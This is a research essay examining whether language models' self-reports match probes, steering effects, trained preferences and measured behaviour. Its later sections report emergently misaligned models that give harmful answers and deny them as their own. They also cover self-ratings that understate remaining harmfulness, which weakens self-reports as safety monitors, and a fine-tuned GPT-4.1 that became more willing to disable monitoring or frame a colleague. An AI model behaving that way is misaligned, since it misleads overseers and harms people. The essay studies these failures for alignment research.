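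The difference comes from when the reading is taken, not from using a single point instead of a whole reply. A single reading at the start of the reply that preceded the question gave associations of only .02 to .14. Martorell and Bianchi note that the few earlier studies comparing self-reports with an internal measure took that measure after the question, so those studies may have overstated how well the reports describe the state before it.

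Asking the question also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the start of the next ordinary reply. Asking how long the last reply was shifted the same probes just as far, so the question's emotional content can't be the reason. For each probe, all six questions in the study shifted the average score in the same direction, perhaps because they all required a single digit where the model would normally write a few sentences.

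The rating question changed how the turns ranked by probe score, whereas a shift common to every turn would have left the correlation unchanged. Probe scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of .50, but scores after the rating question and at the start of the next ordinary reply correlated only .12. Most of what distinguished one turn from another was gone by the time the model gave its rating.

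The stronger agreement after the question may arise partly because the probe picks up the number that the model is about to give, since the activations at that point go on to produce the digit. Scores taken after the question about length had almost no association with the happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity ratings (.01 to .07). This is consistent with the probe detecting the coming answer, but also with the question itself creating the state that the probe detects.

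### Steering the same eight models

Martorell and Bianchi then asked the same rating questions while steering the model along the matching probe direction, with the text of the conversation unchanged. Between the negative and positive settings, ratings rose by an average of 2.1 points for happiness and 0.9 to 1.0 points for the other three states. The change was significant and in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. (These figures use only the ratings, so the arithmetic link between steering and a probe's reading can't produce them.)

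The averages combine very different results. The happiness self-rating of Llama 3.2 1B rose by 5.3 points, while that of Gemma 3 4B didn't change. In two combinations, the self-rating moved significantly in the opposite direction to the steering. Steering Gemma 3 1B toward impulsivity lowered its impulsivity self-rating by 4.6 points, even though an outside judge found the answer steered toward impulsivity more impulsive in 15 of 20 pairs.

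Steering along any direction might disturb a rating, so Martorell and Bianchi also tried 20 random directions of equal size in the two smallest Llama models. The probe direction beat all 20 in only four of eight combinations. In Llama 3.2 1B, some random directions moved ratings by almost 4 points, and most moved the focus and interest ratings more than the probe directions did. The results for the other models would be more convincing with the same control.

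### Why steering works when natural agreement is weak

A causal effect and a near-zero correlation are compatible because steering covers a much wider range. In Llama 3.2 3B, it moved the probe's reading of the previous reply by 9 to 16 times the reading's ordinary standard deviation. Suppose steering moves a state by 12 ordinary standard deviations and the rating by 1 point. The rating then changes by 1/12, or 0.083 points, for each ordinary standard deviation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point for all sorts of reasons, then across ordinary turns

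r = 0.083 × 1 / 1 = .08

and the state explains 0.7% of the variance in ratings. If a researcher instead collects equal numbers of ratings at −6, 0 and +6 ordinary standard deviations, the steered state has a standard deviation of 4.9, and

r = (0.083 × 4.9) / √(1 + (0.083 × 4.9)²) = .38

The correlation of .08 is about the size of the natural associations in the study, so a researcher who knew only the steering result should not have expected a much larger correlation.

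The timing of the steering also matters, so range isn't the whole explanation. In the main experiment, Martorell and Bianchi steered throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. They repeated this in Llama 3.2 3B with steering during only some of those stages. The table shows how many points the rating changed between the negative and positive settings.

| State | Throughout | Everything before the question | Only the previous reply | From the question on |
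|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.36 |

Steering the previous reply greatly changed the probe's reading of that reply but changed the rating by at most 0.05 points. Apart from some effect on focus, steering affected the ratings only when it continued into the question and answer. The main steering result therefore shows that the rating depends on activations while the model answers. It doesn't show that the rating reports the model's earlier state, which is usually what a user who asks for a self-report wants to know.

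Models can still report some things about earlier activations. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added a concept's direction at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked three models to name the position. Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing. But a large artificial change is much easier to notice than an ordinary shift in tone. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) also found that open models could detect an injected concept even when they couldn't reliably identify it.

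### Ratings that match the wrong probe

The discriminant check failed even after the question, where agreement was strongest. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes. The rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking a probe at random would give 8 on average. In Llama 3.2 3B, the focus rating had an association of .67 with the happiness probe and .03 with the focus probe.

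Counting how often a rating's own probe ranks first is a crude test, and a finer comparison was slightly more favorable. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was .08 lower than its association with the strongest of the other three probes. When Martorell and Bianchi shuffled which probe belonged to which state, the average gap was .15, so the ratings matched their own probes slightly better than chance would predict (p = .013). Happiness had the best result, with its own probe ranking first in five of the eight models.

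Overlap between the probes explains little of the association between self-ratings and mismatched probes, meaning probes for other traits. If the focus rating correlated with the happiness probe only because the focus and happiness directions were similar, these mismatched associations should be stronger for more similar pairs of probes. But the similarity of the directions explained just 3% of the variation in the associations, and the correlation between the probes' scores explained 11%.

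Self-ratings of happiness and focus correlated .42 across turns, while the happiness and focus probes correlated −.05 before the question and .16 after it. Self-ratings also correlated nearly as strongly with the model's ratings of how the user seemed (.27 to .38) as with its ratings of how the assistant seemed (.31 to .44). The model may rate everything and everyone higher when a conversation is going well.

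### Too little variation, poor probes or poor ratings

In the formula for r, the natural association before the question could be low because the states hardly varied (small var T), the probe barely responded to them (small b), or the rating barely responded to them (small a). The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the other results help.

Small natural variation is probably only part of the reason that self-ratings and probe scores agree weakly in ordinary conversations. When Martorell and Bianchi told the models to reply in the happiest or saddest way possible, the two kinds of reply differed on the happiness probe by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, as measured in ordinary conversation. For focus, the gap between the two extremes was 6.7. Ordinary conversation therefore covers only part of what these models can express. But the turns did differ in a repeatable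 way, with a correlation of .50 between consecutive replies. Agreement was also stronger after the question, even though the typical standard deviation of probe scores there was one-fifth as large as at the start of an ordinary reply. And in Llama 3.2 3B, steering the previous reply created far more variation than any conversation would, without changing the rating.

The happiest-and-saddest test is the best evidence that probes trained on persona prompts still work in a normal conversation. Martorell and Bianchi had the models regenerate replies in the middle of the conversations under instructions to express one pole or the other, deleted the instruction, and read the probe on the new reply. The score was higher for the intended pole in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31. Steering passed a separate test, in which the outside judge compared pairs of answers steered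 in opposite directions and picked the intended one 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and state. These tests rule out the possibility that the probes are useless in long conversations or have nothing to do with how a reply sounds.

The tests don't rule out the possibility that the probes respond mainly to tone. The training prompts asked for cheerful or subdued wording, and the instructions in the validation test in effect did the same. Two replies could be equally cheerful even if the model was happier when writing one of them, in whatever sense "happy" applies to a model, if any. These probes might miss that difference. The tests also don't show that the probes can rank small differences that arise without instructions, which the comparison across ordinary conversations requires.

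Noise in the probes is a less likely explanation. The happiness probe's reading at the start of a reply had a median correlation of .45 with its average over the same reply. Even if .45 were the probe's reliability, correcting for it would raise the happiness association only from .11 to .11/√.45, or .16.

A smaller version of the study gives a better reason for caution about the probes. It used 40 conversations with Llama 3.2 3B, and its probes were built without the rescaling step and averaged over neighboring layers. Ratings correlated .76 with the interest probe and .68 with the happiness probe before the question. In the larger study, the adjusted associations for the same model were .02 and .06. Drift can't explain the gap, because the correlations in the smaller version were already above .50 at the first turn. The two versions differ in too many ways to tell which choice was responsible,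 but the near-zero results may depend partly on how the probes were built.

The remaining possibility is that the ratings don't measure the state. The probe validation doesn't bear directly on this, because it deliberately left the ratings out, but the failed discriminant check and the steering by position both suggest it. A general tendency to give high or low numbers, like the response bias found between models, would lower the validity correlations if the probes don't share it. The wording of the question seems to matter less. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last reply, instead of how it felt right now, raised the ratings' associations with the probe reading taken before the question by at most .05.

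Of the three explanations, poor ratings fit the most results, with small natural variation adding to the problem. A useful next test would be to ask the model to rate itself after the instructed happy and sad replies, with the instruction deleted. If the ratings still didn't differ, lack of variation would be an unlikely reason. If they did differ, the model might just be judging the text of its last reply, as any reader could, so the researcher would also need another model to rate the same conversation.

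Within the range of sizes tested, the association before the question did not increase significantly with model size in either the Llama or the Gemma family. In larger models, ratings of different states were less correlated with one another, but they did not match the probes for the same states any better.

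## Training random preferences into a model

In ordinary conversation, nobody knows what state a model is in, so when its self-rating and a probe disagree, either could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a randomly chosen trait into a model and comparing both measures with the known answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with preferences in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. For example, an agent named Macbeth always chose between condos, and one named Thor always chose between refrigerators.

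### One agent, from training to report

Each agent's options differed on five attributes. Plunkett and colleagues gave the agent a weight for each one, drawn from −100 to 100 with every value equally likely. One agent, Jason Bourne, chose between central vacuum systems. The two options below come from one of the study's prompts, but the ranges and weights are invented.

| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Range | (A − B) / range | Weight | Product |
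|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 700 | −0.47 | −60 | 28.2 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 20 | 0.15 | 80 | 12.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 30 | 12.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 25 | 0.56 | −90 | −50.4 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 |

The products add up to 3.8, which is above zero, so this Bourne picks option A. He likes noise and weak suction and dislikes long hoses. The training data contained 50 choices like this for each agent, or 5,000 in all, but not the weights.

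To find out which weights the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices per agent, each in a fresh conversation. They then fitted a logistic regression for each agent:

log odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅

Each d is the difference between the options on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range, and each β is the estimated weight. If the model tends to reject the longer hose when the other attributes are about equal, the estimate for hose reach is negative. If the estimate were −1.7, lengthening one option's hose by the full range would multiply the odds of the model choosing that option by e^(−1.7), or about 0.18.

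Finally, in ten more conversations per agent, Plunkett and colleagues showed the model two options and asked how heavily it weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, without stating a choice, then averaged the ten answers. The model might report −65 for hose reach. It couldn't work out these weights from its choices, because they were in other conversations.

### Installed, estimated and reported weights

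With five attributes for each of 100 agents, every correlation has 500 data points.

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed and estimated | .84 | .87 |
| Reported and estimated | .54 | .50 |
| Reported by the untrained model and estimated | .10 | −.01 |
| Reported and estimated, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

The correlations of .84 and .87 show that the training worked. The validity correlations are .54 and .50.

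Fifty choices give a noisy estimate of five weights, but noise explains only a little of the disagreement. For GPT-4o, the estimates correlate at .84 with the installed weights, so the square root of their reliability is at least .84. Correcting the .54 for this noise would therefore raise it to at most .64 (.54/.84).

For the last row of the table, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, on one accurate report for each of 50 agents, and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The improvement may partly come from learning how to use the scale. A model that avoids noise could reasonably rate its weight as 80, meaning that noise matters a lot, but the researchers would count only −80 as correct. Training on accurate reports would teach the model when to use a minus sign for all the agents at once. Asking for the direction and the strength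 separately would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the scale.

### Why the weights had to be random

If the agents had sensible preferences, common sense would be a shared cause of the model's choices and its reports. A model could rely on the general knowledge that people like quiet vacuum cleaners both to choose quiet ones for Bourne and to report that he dislikes noise. The two measures would then agree even if the report drew only on that knowledge.

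Random weights break this link, because Bourne is as likely to want a loud machine as a quiet one. Some common sense might still survive the training and affect both the choices and the reports. To check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models for the same reports, without the preference training. Those reports correlated only .10 and −.01 with the trained models' estimated weights, so guessing explains little of the .54 and .50 correlations.

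Random assignment also keeps response bias from creating a correlation, because a model that gives high numbers to everything will do so whether the installed weight is 80 or −80. The prompts contain only a name and two products, so no trait word can affect both measures, as "extremely talkative" could in a persona prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt much of the evidence that models can introspect, but they credit the study with strong controls against inferring the answer from the prompt.

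### What the 500 points can show

All 500 points come from one network after one round of training. The 95% interval around GPT-4o's .54 runs from .47 to .62, but it covers only what might happen with more attributes in that network, not in other models or even another copy of GPT-4o trained on different weights.

The correlation also isn't for one trait across subjects, since each model has only one installed weight for hose reach. The study can show that GPT-4o reports a higher weight for Bourne on noise than on hose reach, but not that a model with a higher installed weight on hose reach than another model also reports a higher one.

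The correlation also depends on the range of the weights. Real preferences may vary much less than weights spread evenly from −100 to 100. If the spread of the weights were halved and the errors in the reports stayed the same size, a correlation of .54 would fall to .31.

A wide range on both sides of zero also gives a lot of credit for getting the direction right. If a model reported only +1 or −1, always with the correct sign, its reports would correlate with evenly spread weights at

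average size of a weight / SD of the weights = 50 / 57.7 = .87

If the model got the sign right for a share p of the attributes, regardless of how strong the preferences were, the correlation would be .87 × (2p − 1). A correlation of .54 would then require the right sign 81% of the time, and .74 would require it 93% of the time. The reports may well also contain information about strength, but the correlations alone don't show it. Correlating the absolute values of the reported and estimated weights would test this directly.

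### Newer models

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Every size learned to choose well, and the installed and estimated weights correlated at about .9. But only the largest model began to report the new preferences accurately. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices became clearly negative, and Atkinson and colleagues could not explain why.

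Even in the largest model, the reports became accurate long after the choices did. At an early checkpoint in a tuned training run, the choices correlated .82 with the installed weights, but the reports correlated only .25 with the choices. By a later checkpoint, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83. A researcher using the same questions would have judged the self-report poor at the earlier checkpoint and excellent at the later one.

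The average correlation of .83 shows what is possible more than what is typical, because Atkinson and colleagues chose the training settings from 15 random combinations, partly because those settings produced accurate reports. They also computed the correlations within each character before averaging them, which makes .83 hard to compare with Plunkett and colleagues' .54. When the model could reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training, so the low early score may partly reflect having to answer immediately.

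Results for Google's Gemma 4 were similarly mixed. Across 15 training configurations, only runs with the 31-billion-parameter model reached both a correlation of at least .9 for choices and one of at least .8 for reports. In the other runs where the model learned the choices well, its reports correlated with its choices at .3 or less.

### Training may also teach the description

Because the preferences were assigned at random, we can conclude that the training changed both the choices and the reports, but not that the model produces its report by consulting the preference behind its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices may also have taught the model to give matching reports without examining anything when it answers.

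*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin or continue its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model then got better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although the training included no such questions. It may simply have learned to associate each of the 500 questions with a word, and given that word whether it was asked for an answer or a prediction.

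Researchers can also train a model's description of its behavior separately from the behavior. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. They trained some copies to explain the true rule, some to give a false one and some to give no explanation, and kept only copies that followed their rule at least 95% of the time. Reading true explanations raised another model's accuracy at predicting new decisions from 73.0% to 81.8%, while reading false ones lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%. The models behaved about equally consistently in each group, so how well a self-report matches behavior can depend on how the model was trained to explain itself.

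The accuracy of a model's reports also depends on which layers are trained. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained every layer. Training only later layers never produced this improvement. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be early enough in the network for the model's existing mechanisms to put it into words.

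They then tested more directly whether reports and choices share a source. They trained 64 small add-ons, each for a single character, half on top of the early checkpoint and half on top of the late one. For each add-on, they estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the choices and to the reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions averaged .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the inaccurate ones. This is some evidence that accurate reports draw on the same weights as the choices, but the groups overlapped, and across 100 characters in a single model, similarity and accuracy correlated only .20.

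### Preferences the models already had

Plunkett and colleagues also tested the models on 100 new agents for whom they had trained no preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Reported weights correlated with estimated weights at .46 in GPT-4o and .40 in GPT-4o mini. After the models were trained on accurate reports, the correlations rose to .71 and .70, even though that training had used only the installed preferences.

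Common sense is a serious confound here because nobody randomized these weights. A model that thinks Valjean would want cheap cereal can choose it for him and report that price matters. Atkinson and colleagues found some agreement between reports and choices in all but the smallest Qwen models before any preference training, and this agreement grew with model size. They too suspected that common sense was the cause.

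A useful control is to ask a model the same question about other models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had models predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, across the conditions of nine behavioral tests. Predictions from a description of the situation correlated .04 on average with the measured rates. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to .24, but asking them to predict what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same questions gave .28. These tasks differ from weighing cereals, so the .04 doesn't contradict the .46, but the .28 suggests that some of the .46 could be knowledge that any capable model has.

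The improvement after training could also come from general knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained three open models to predict their own behavior, and all three improved. But in one test, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than a trained Llama did. Plunkett and colleagues also estimated the native weights from choices made before the report training, which may have changed those choices. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own behavioral record changed that behavior, so it would be safer to measure the choices again after training.

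Installed preferences may be easier to describe. *The Quine Test* (2026) gave one model's description of itself to another model and compared their choices on 110 items. On average, descriptions of native preferences didn't help the second model match the first model's choices. But when an explicit policy had installed the preferences, the description helped almost as much as the policy's text. A high correlation for installed preferences is therefore weak evidence about native ones.

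### Twenty separately trained variants

A stronger design would make each data point a separate trained variant and randomize the traits across variants. Take caution and generosity, each at a high or a low level. That makes 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, and with five copies of each,

4 combinations × 5 copies = 20 variants

The researcher trains each variant from the same starting model, then gives it a questionnaire and a behavioral test in separate conversations. The validity correlation for caution now has 20 data points, each from a different set of weights.

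Crossing the traits also allows a discriminant check. Half of the cautious variants are generous and half are not, so the installed traits have a correlation of exactly zero. If self-rated caution still predicts generous behavior, something other than the assignment links them. Assigning each trait by coin flip would make the check less precise, because chance correlations between the two traits would have a standard deviation of about .23.

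The copies are necessary because two training runs on the same data don't produce the same model. A run's random seed sets things like the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned sets of five models that differed only in the seed. In the most extreme case, scores for harmful answers within a set ranged from .73 to .82. With one variant per combination, a researcher couldn't separate the effect of the caution training from the effect of the seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), for example, trained 30 variants with a single seed, so it couldn't estimate how much the seed mattered. Ideally, each copy would also get newly written training examples, so that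 one batch's peculiarities don't affect all five.

Every trait comparison uses all 20 variants, ten high on the trait and ten low. That is enough to detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations between copies with 80% power. The number of variants needed grows quickly with more traits, to 40 for three traits and 160 for five.

With only two levels, a large gap between the high and low variants can produce a strong correlation by itself. The researcher can check for this by subtracting each combination's average from its five copies and correlating what is left. A positive correlation would mean that the questionnaire also detects unintended differences, which is closer to how it would be used with ordinary models. But 20 variants are too few to estimate this correlation well, since an estimate of zero would have an interval of roughly −.48 to .48. Spreading the variants over several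 levels, including moderate ones, would help show whether the questionnaire can detect smaller differences.

Side effects of training could also make the two measures correlate. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes pairs of models that show a trained behavior about equally often, although one has lost much of its general ability to chat. If the caution training damaged some variants, they might respond oddly on both the questionnaire and the behavioral test. The researcher should test general ability in every variant and train some extra copies on neutral examples.

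Validating a probe also requires more than one training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) installed the same quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways, and found that the method strongly affected how well researchers could detect the quirks inside the model. A probe validated on only one kind of variant may fail on the others, and on models whose traits came from ordinary post-training or training on harmful data.

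## The same model at different stages of training

Researchers don't always have to train variants themselves, because developers often release an open model twice, as a base model before post-training and as an assistant afterward. Unlike the preferences in the previous experiments, post-training isn't random, and it changes far more than one trait. But much else stays the same between the two releases.

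Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave a questionnaire to 206 open models from 11 organizations. They could score 67 of these both before and after post-training. The 48 statements form two scales, each scored from 0 to 1:

- The distress scale covers claims that developers tend to train assistants not to make about themselves. Its statements mention overwhelming emotions and a racing heart, but also laziness and an ambition to gain power.
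- The warmth scale covers claims that assistants are free to make, such as liking the people they deal with, enjoying little things and knowing what gives their life meaning.

The study has no behavioral measure and no probe, so it can't show whether models with higher self-reported warmth treat users any better. It is useful here because it shows how much the training stage can change self-reports, which are one of the two measures in a validity correlation.

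### What a before-and-after pair removes

Let s stand for everything that affects both versions' scores equally, such as the model's size and the text it first learned from. Then

score before = s + error₁

score after = s + change + error₂

Subtracting the first score from the second leaves change + error₂ − error₁, so the stable part, s, drops out. In a validity study, a researcher would compute this difference for a self-report and a behavioral measure in every pair, then correlate the two sets of differences. A stable difference between developers that raises scores on both measures could not create that correlation. But each difference score has twice the error variance of a single score if the two errors are independent and equally large.

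The warmth score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average. The distress score rose by only .04 on average, but the changes in individual pairs ranged from −.39 to +.41. In one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the distress score fell from .47 to .08.

These mixed changes arise partly because post-training seems to affect large and small models differently. Model size was unrelated to distress scores among base models (r = .11), but larger post-trained models had lower distress scores (r = −.42). The distress scale was less reliable in base models, but that alone would have weakened a correlation of −.42 only to about −.35. The pattern also appeared in 11 of 14 groups of post-trained siblings from the same generation. Plisiecki and colleagues found the pattern in a post hoc analysis, so it needs to be tested on a new sample of models. The pattern also shows a limit of pairing, which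 removes the direct effect of size on the scores but not any effect of size on how much the scores change.

Comparing the pairs doesn't hold the test format fixed either. Base models rarely gave usable answers in a chat format, so the researchers restricted them to the numbers on the rating scale, while most assistants answered in their usual chat format. In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, the warmth score rose from .14 to .72 after the first stage of post-training, then changed to .66 and .65 after the next two. The large rise came at the only step where the test format also changed. Testing the assistants in the base models' format would help show how much of the rise came from training.

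Post-training also made the models more alike in warmth. The middle 80% of base models spanned a range of .30, compared with .19 for the released assistants. Some of the base models' wider range is probably noise, but a validity study of assistants alone would include less variation.

### A difference correlated with its own part

Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer the questionnaire as a typical person would. For the distress statements, they subtracted each model's answers about itself from its answers as a typical person. A large gap means that the model attributes distress to people but not to itself. The gap correlated −.45 with the distress score among base models and −.86 among post-trained ones. The researchers conclude that post-training turned a loose tendency into a policy about what the model may claim.

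The subtraction produces much of this correlation by itself. Let P be the answers about the model itself and H the answers as a person. If P and H are unrelated, then

r(H − P, P) = −SD of P / √(var H + var P)

This correlation is −.71 if H and P vary equally, and −.89 if H varies half as much as P. Judging by the published percentiles, the gap and the distress score had about the same spread within each stage. Together with the published correlations, this implies that H varied about as much as P in base models and about half as much in post-trained ones. If the answers were unrelated, the correlations would then be roughly −.69 in base models and −.88 in post-trained ones.

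So the −.86 is about what the arithmetic alone would produce. The −.45 is weaker, probably because base models that agreed with more statements about themselves also agreed with more when answering as a person. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is partly mechanical and rely more on the average answers. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter with the lowest distress scores endorsed distress statements at .19 when answering as themselves and .47 when answering as a person. For the highest quarter, the figures were .54 and .58.

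Correlating a before-and-after change with the score before training has the same problem. An unusually low first score makes the change look larger, even if the score was low only by chance.

### Putting both stages in one plot

Suppose a researcher adds a behavioral measure of warmth and plots every release together. In these invented examples, o marks a base model and x marks a post-trained one.

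```
Behavior
5 |              x  x
4 |              x  x
3 |
2 |  o  o
1 |  o  o
  +---------------------------
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9   Self-rating
```

Within each stage, the two measures are unrelated. But post-training raises both of them, so the correlation across all eight points is .92.

```
Behavior
5 |           o
4 |        o                 x
3 |     o                 x
2 |  o                 x
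1 |                 x
  +---------------------------
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9   Self-rating
```

Here the measures are perfectly correlated within each stage. Post-training raises self-ratings by five points and lowers warm behavior by one, perhaps because it teaches the models to describe themselves as warm while making them more businesslike. The correlation across all eight points is zero because the difference between the stages cancels the agreement within them.

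Subtracting each stage's average from its scores corrects the problem in both examples, but it doesn't remove differences between models within a stage, such as how readily they agree with statements. In the real data, the distress and warmth scores correlated .52 among base models, .30 among post-trained ones and .36 in the pooled sample. After the researchers adjusted for the habit of agreeing, the correlation fell to .26 among base models and .06 among post-trained ones.

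The changes within pairs showed the same problem. Changes in distress and warmth correlated .26 before a similar adjustment and −.03 after it. A general change in how readily models agree can therefore make two different traits seem to change together, even when each model is compared with itself.

### Making models harmful, then harmless again

Researchers can also create the stages through which they follow a model. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained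 every copy again on correct answers or secure code, which made 15 models, including the originals.

The researchers measured harmfulness by giving each model 320 provocative prompts, ten times each. GPT-4.1 rated the answers, and the researchers kept the most harmful answer to each prompt. The models also reported whether they were harmless or harmful in four ways: by choosing a word, giving a number, rating statements about themselves, and answering in a language that the prompt had assigned to harmless or harmful agents. Each cell below gives measured harmfulness and then self-rated harmfulness, both from 0 to 1.

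| Training | Full model | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .07, .00 | .08, .00 | .07, .06 |
| Wrong trivia | .80, .64 | .60, .59 | .73, .63 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia | .18, .00 | .52, .26 | .60, .17 |
| Insecure code | .41, .59 | .56, .24 | .21, .27 |
| Insecure, then secure code | .17, .08 | .32, .31 | .23, .31 |

The rank correlation between the two measures was .79 across the 15 models. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of their own harmfulness and that self-reports could help monitor safety.

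An ordinary correlation computed from the table is also .79, but about three-quarters of the covariance comes from differences between the averages of the three stages. Subtracting those averages lowers the correlation to .52. Subtracting the average of each row instead lowers it to .43, with an interval of roughly −.23 to .82. These models provide good evidence that both measures detect a drastic change, but little evidence that self-reports can be used to tell which of two misaligned models is worse. Because the 15 models come from only three starting models, they also provide fewer independent comparisons than 15 unrelated models would.

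The most worrying result for monitoring came from the nano model trained on trivia. After the second round of training, its self-rating fell from .63 to .17, but its measured harmfulness fell only from .73 to .60. Someone relying on the self-rating would have thought the problem was mostly fixed.

The scoring may exaggerate this gap. A model that gives a harmful answer to a prompt 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − .9¹⁰) of giving at least one harmful answer in ten tries. The behavioral measure therefore shows how harmful a model can be, while the self-rating averages hundreds of answers about what it is usually like. Averaging the ten answers too would make the two measures easier to compare.

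### One broad change can move every measure

The training made the models more harmful and also raised their self-ratings as evil, dishonest, unhelpful, misaligned and better feared than trusted. In the published averages, measured harmfulness correlated .79 with self-rated harmfulness, .81 with self-rated dishonesty and .75 with self-rated unhelpfulness. Some overlap is reasonable because these traits are related, but self-rated harmfulness doesn't pass a discriminant check if self-rated dishonesty predicts harmful answers slightly better.

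Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found part of a possible common mechanism. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they identified the five *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in a text, that pushed its activations most toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three copies. In the finance copy, replacing the output of the top five with the original model's reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, while the rate was 55.3% with random replacements. The reduction was also large in the sports copy but smaller in the medical copy.

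This test covered only nine prompts and didn't include self-reports, but its result makes it more plausible that different kinds of narrow training cause much of the same internal change. If that change also alters how a model describes itself, two measures of almost any trait it affects will be correlated.

A simpler shared cause could explain some of the trivia results. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself harmful because "harmless" would be the right answer. The same habit could make it give bad advice, and training on correct answers would reverse both. Consistent with this, the trivia models' self-ratings were highest when they had to choose between two words and lowest when they gave a number. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that training may have taught the models to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection.

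The insecure-code models often gave random or irrelevant output, such as coding instructions. The researchers scored ambiguous word and language answers as .5, and a model choosing at random would also average about .5. That is far above the original models' near-zero ratings, so damage alone could raise a model's self-rated harmfulness.

### Can self-report and behavior move separately?

Training can make a model more harmful without making it identify as misaligned. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compared models trained on six kinds of bad data. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice behaved harmfully and identified as misaligned. Those trained on insecure code, security or legal data gave harmful answers at comparable rates, but they identified as aligned and denied that their harmful answers were their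 own.

The choice of training data can therefore determine the validity correlation. If three original models score 0 on both harmful behavior and self-rated harmfulness, and three finance-trained models score 1 on both, the correlation is 1. Adding three models trained on legal data, which score 1 on harmful behavior and 0 on self-rated harmfulness, lowers it to .50. With only the original and legal models, self-rated harmfulness doesn't vary, so the correlation is undefined.

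The results for insecure code also differ between studies, since training on it raised self-rated harmfulness in all three sizes of GPT-4.1. The relation between self-report and behavior can therefore differ even when the training data is of the same kind.

Changing a model's self-description without also changing its behavior seems to be harder. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to prefer unpopular art, which made it broadly misaligned. They then trained the original GPT-4.1 on the misaligned model's statements about itself. The new copy became slightly more misaligned overall than the model that made the statements. The increase was in scenarios where it could disable monitoring or frame a colleague. Training on the original GPT-4.1's self-reports didn't have a similar effect.

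Training a model on descriptions of itself can change its behavior. If a misaligned model wrote the descriptions, the change may come from subtle patterns in the text rather than from what it says, because such patterns can pass on a model's traits whatever the topic. Training another copy on the misaligned model's writing about a topic such as gardening would test this.

Tagade and colleagues also changed how well models recognized their own writing. They trained Qwen and Seed models to say which of two summaries was theirs, using answers assigned at random. This training made emergent misalignment worse, whether it was done before or after the harmful training. Training with the correct answers reduced misalignment. But after the harmful training, training on general-knowledge questions or correct medical advice also reduced it, so the reduction at that stage is not good evidence for a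 special link between self-recognition and behavior.

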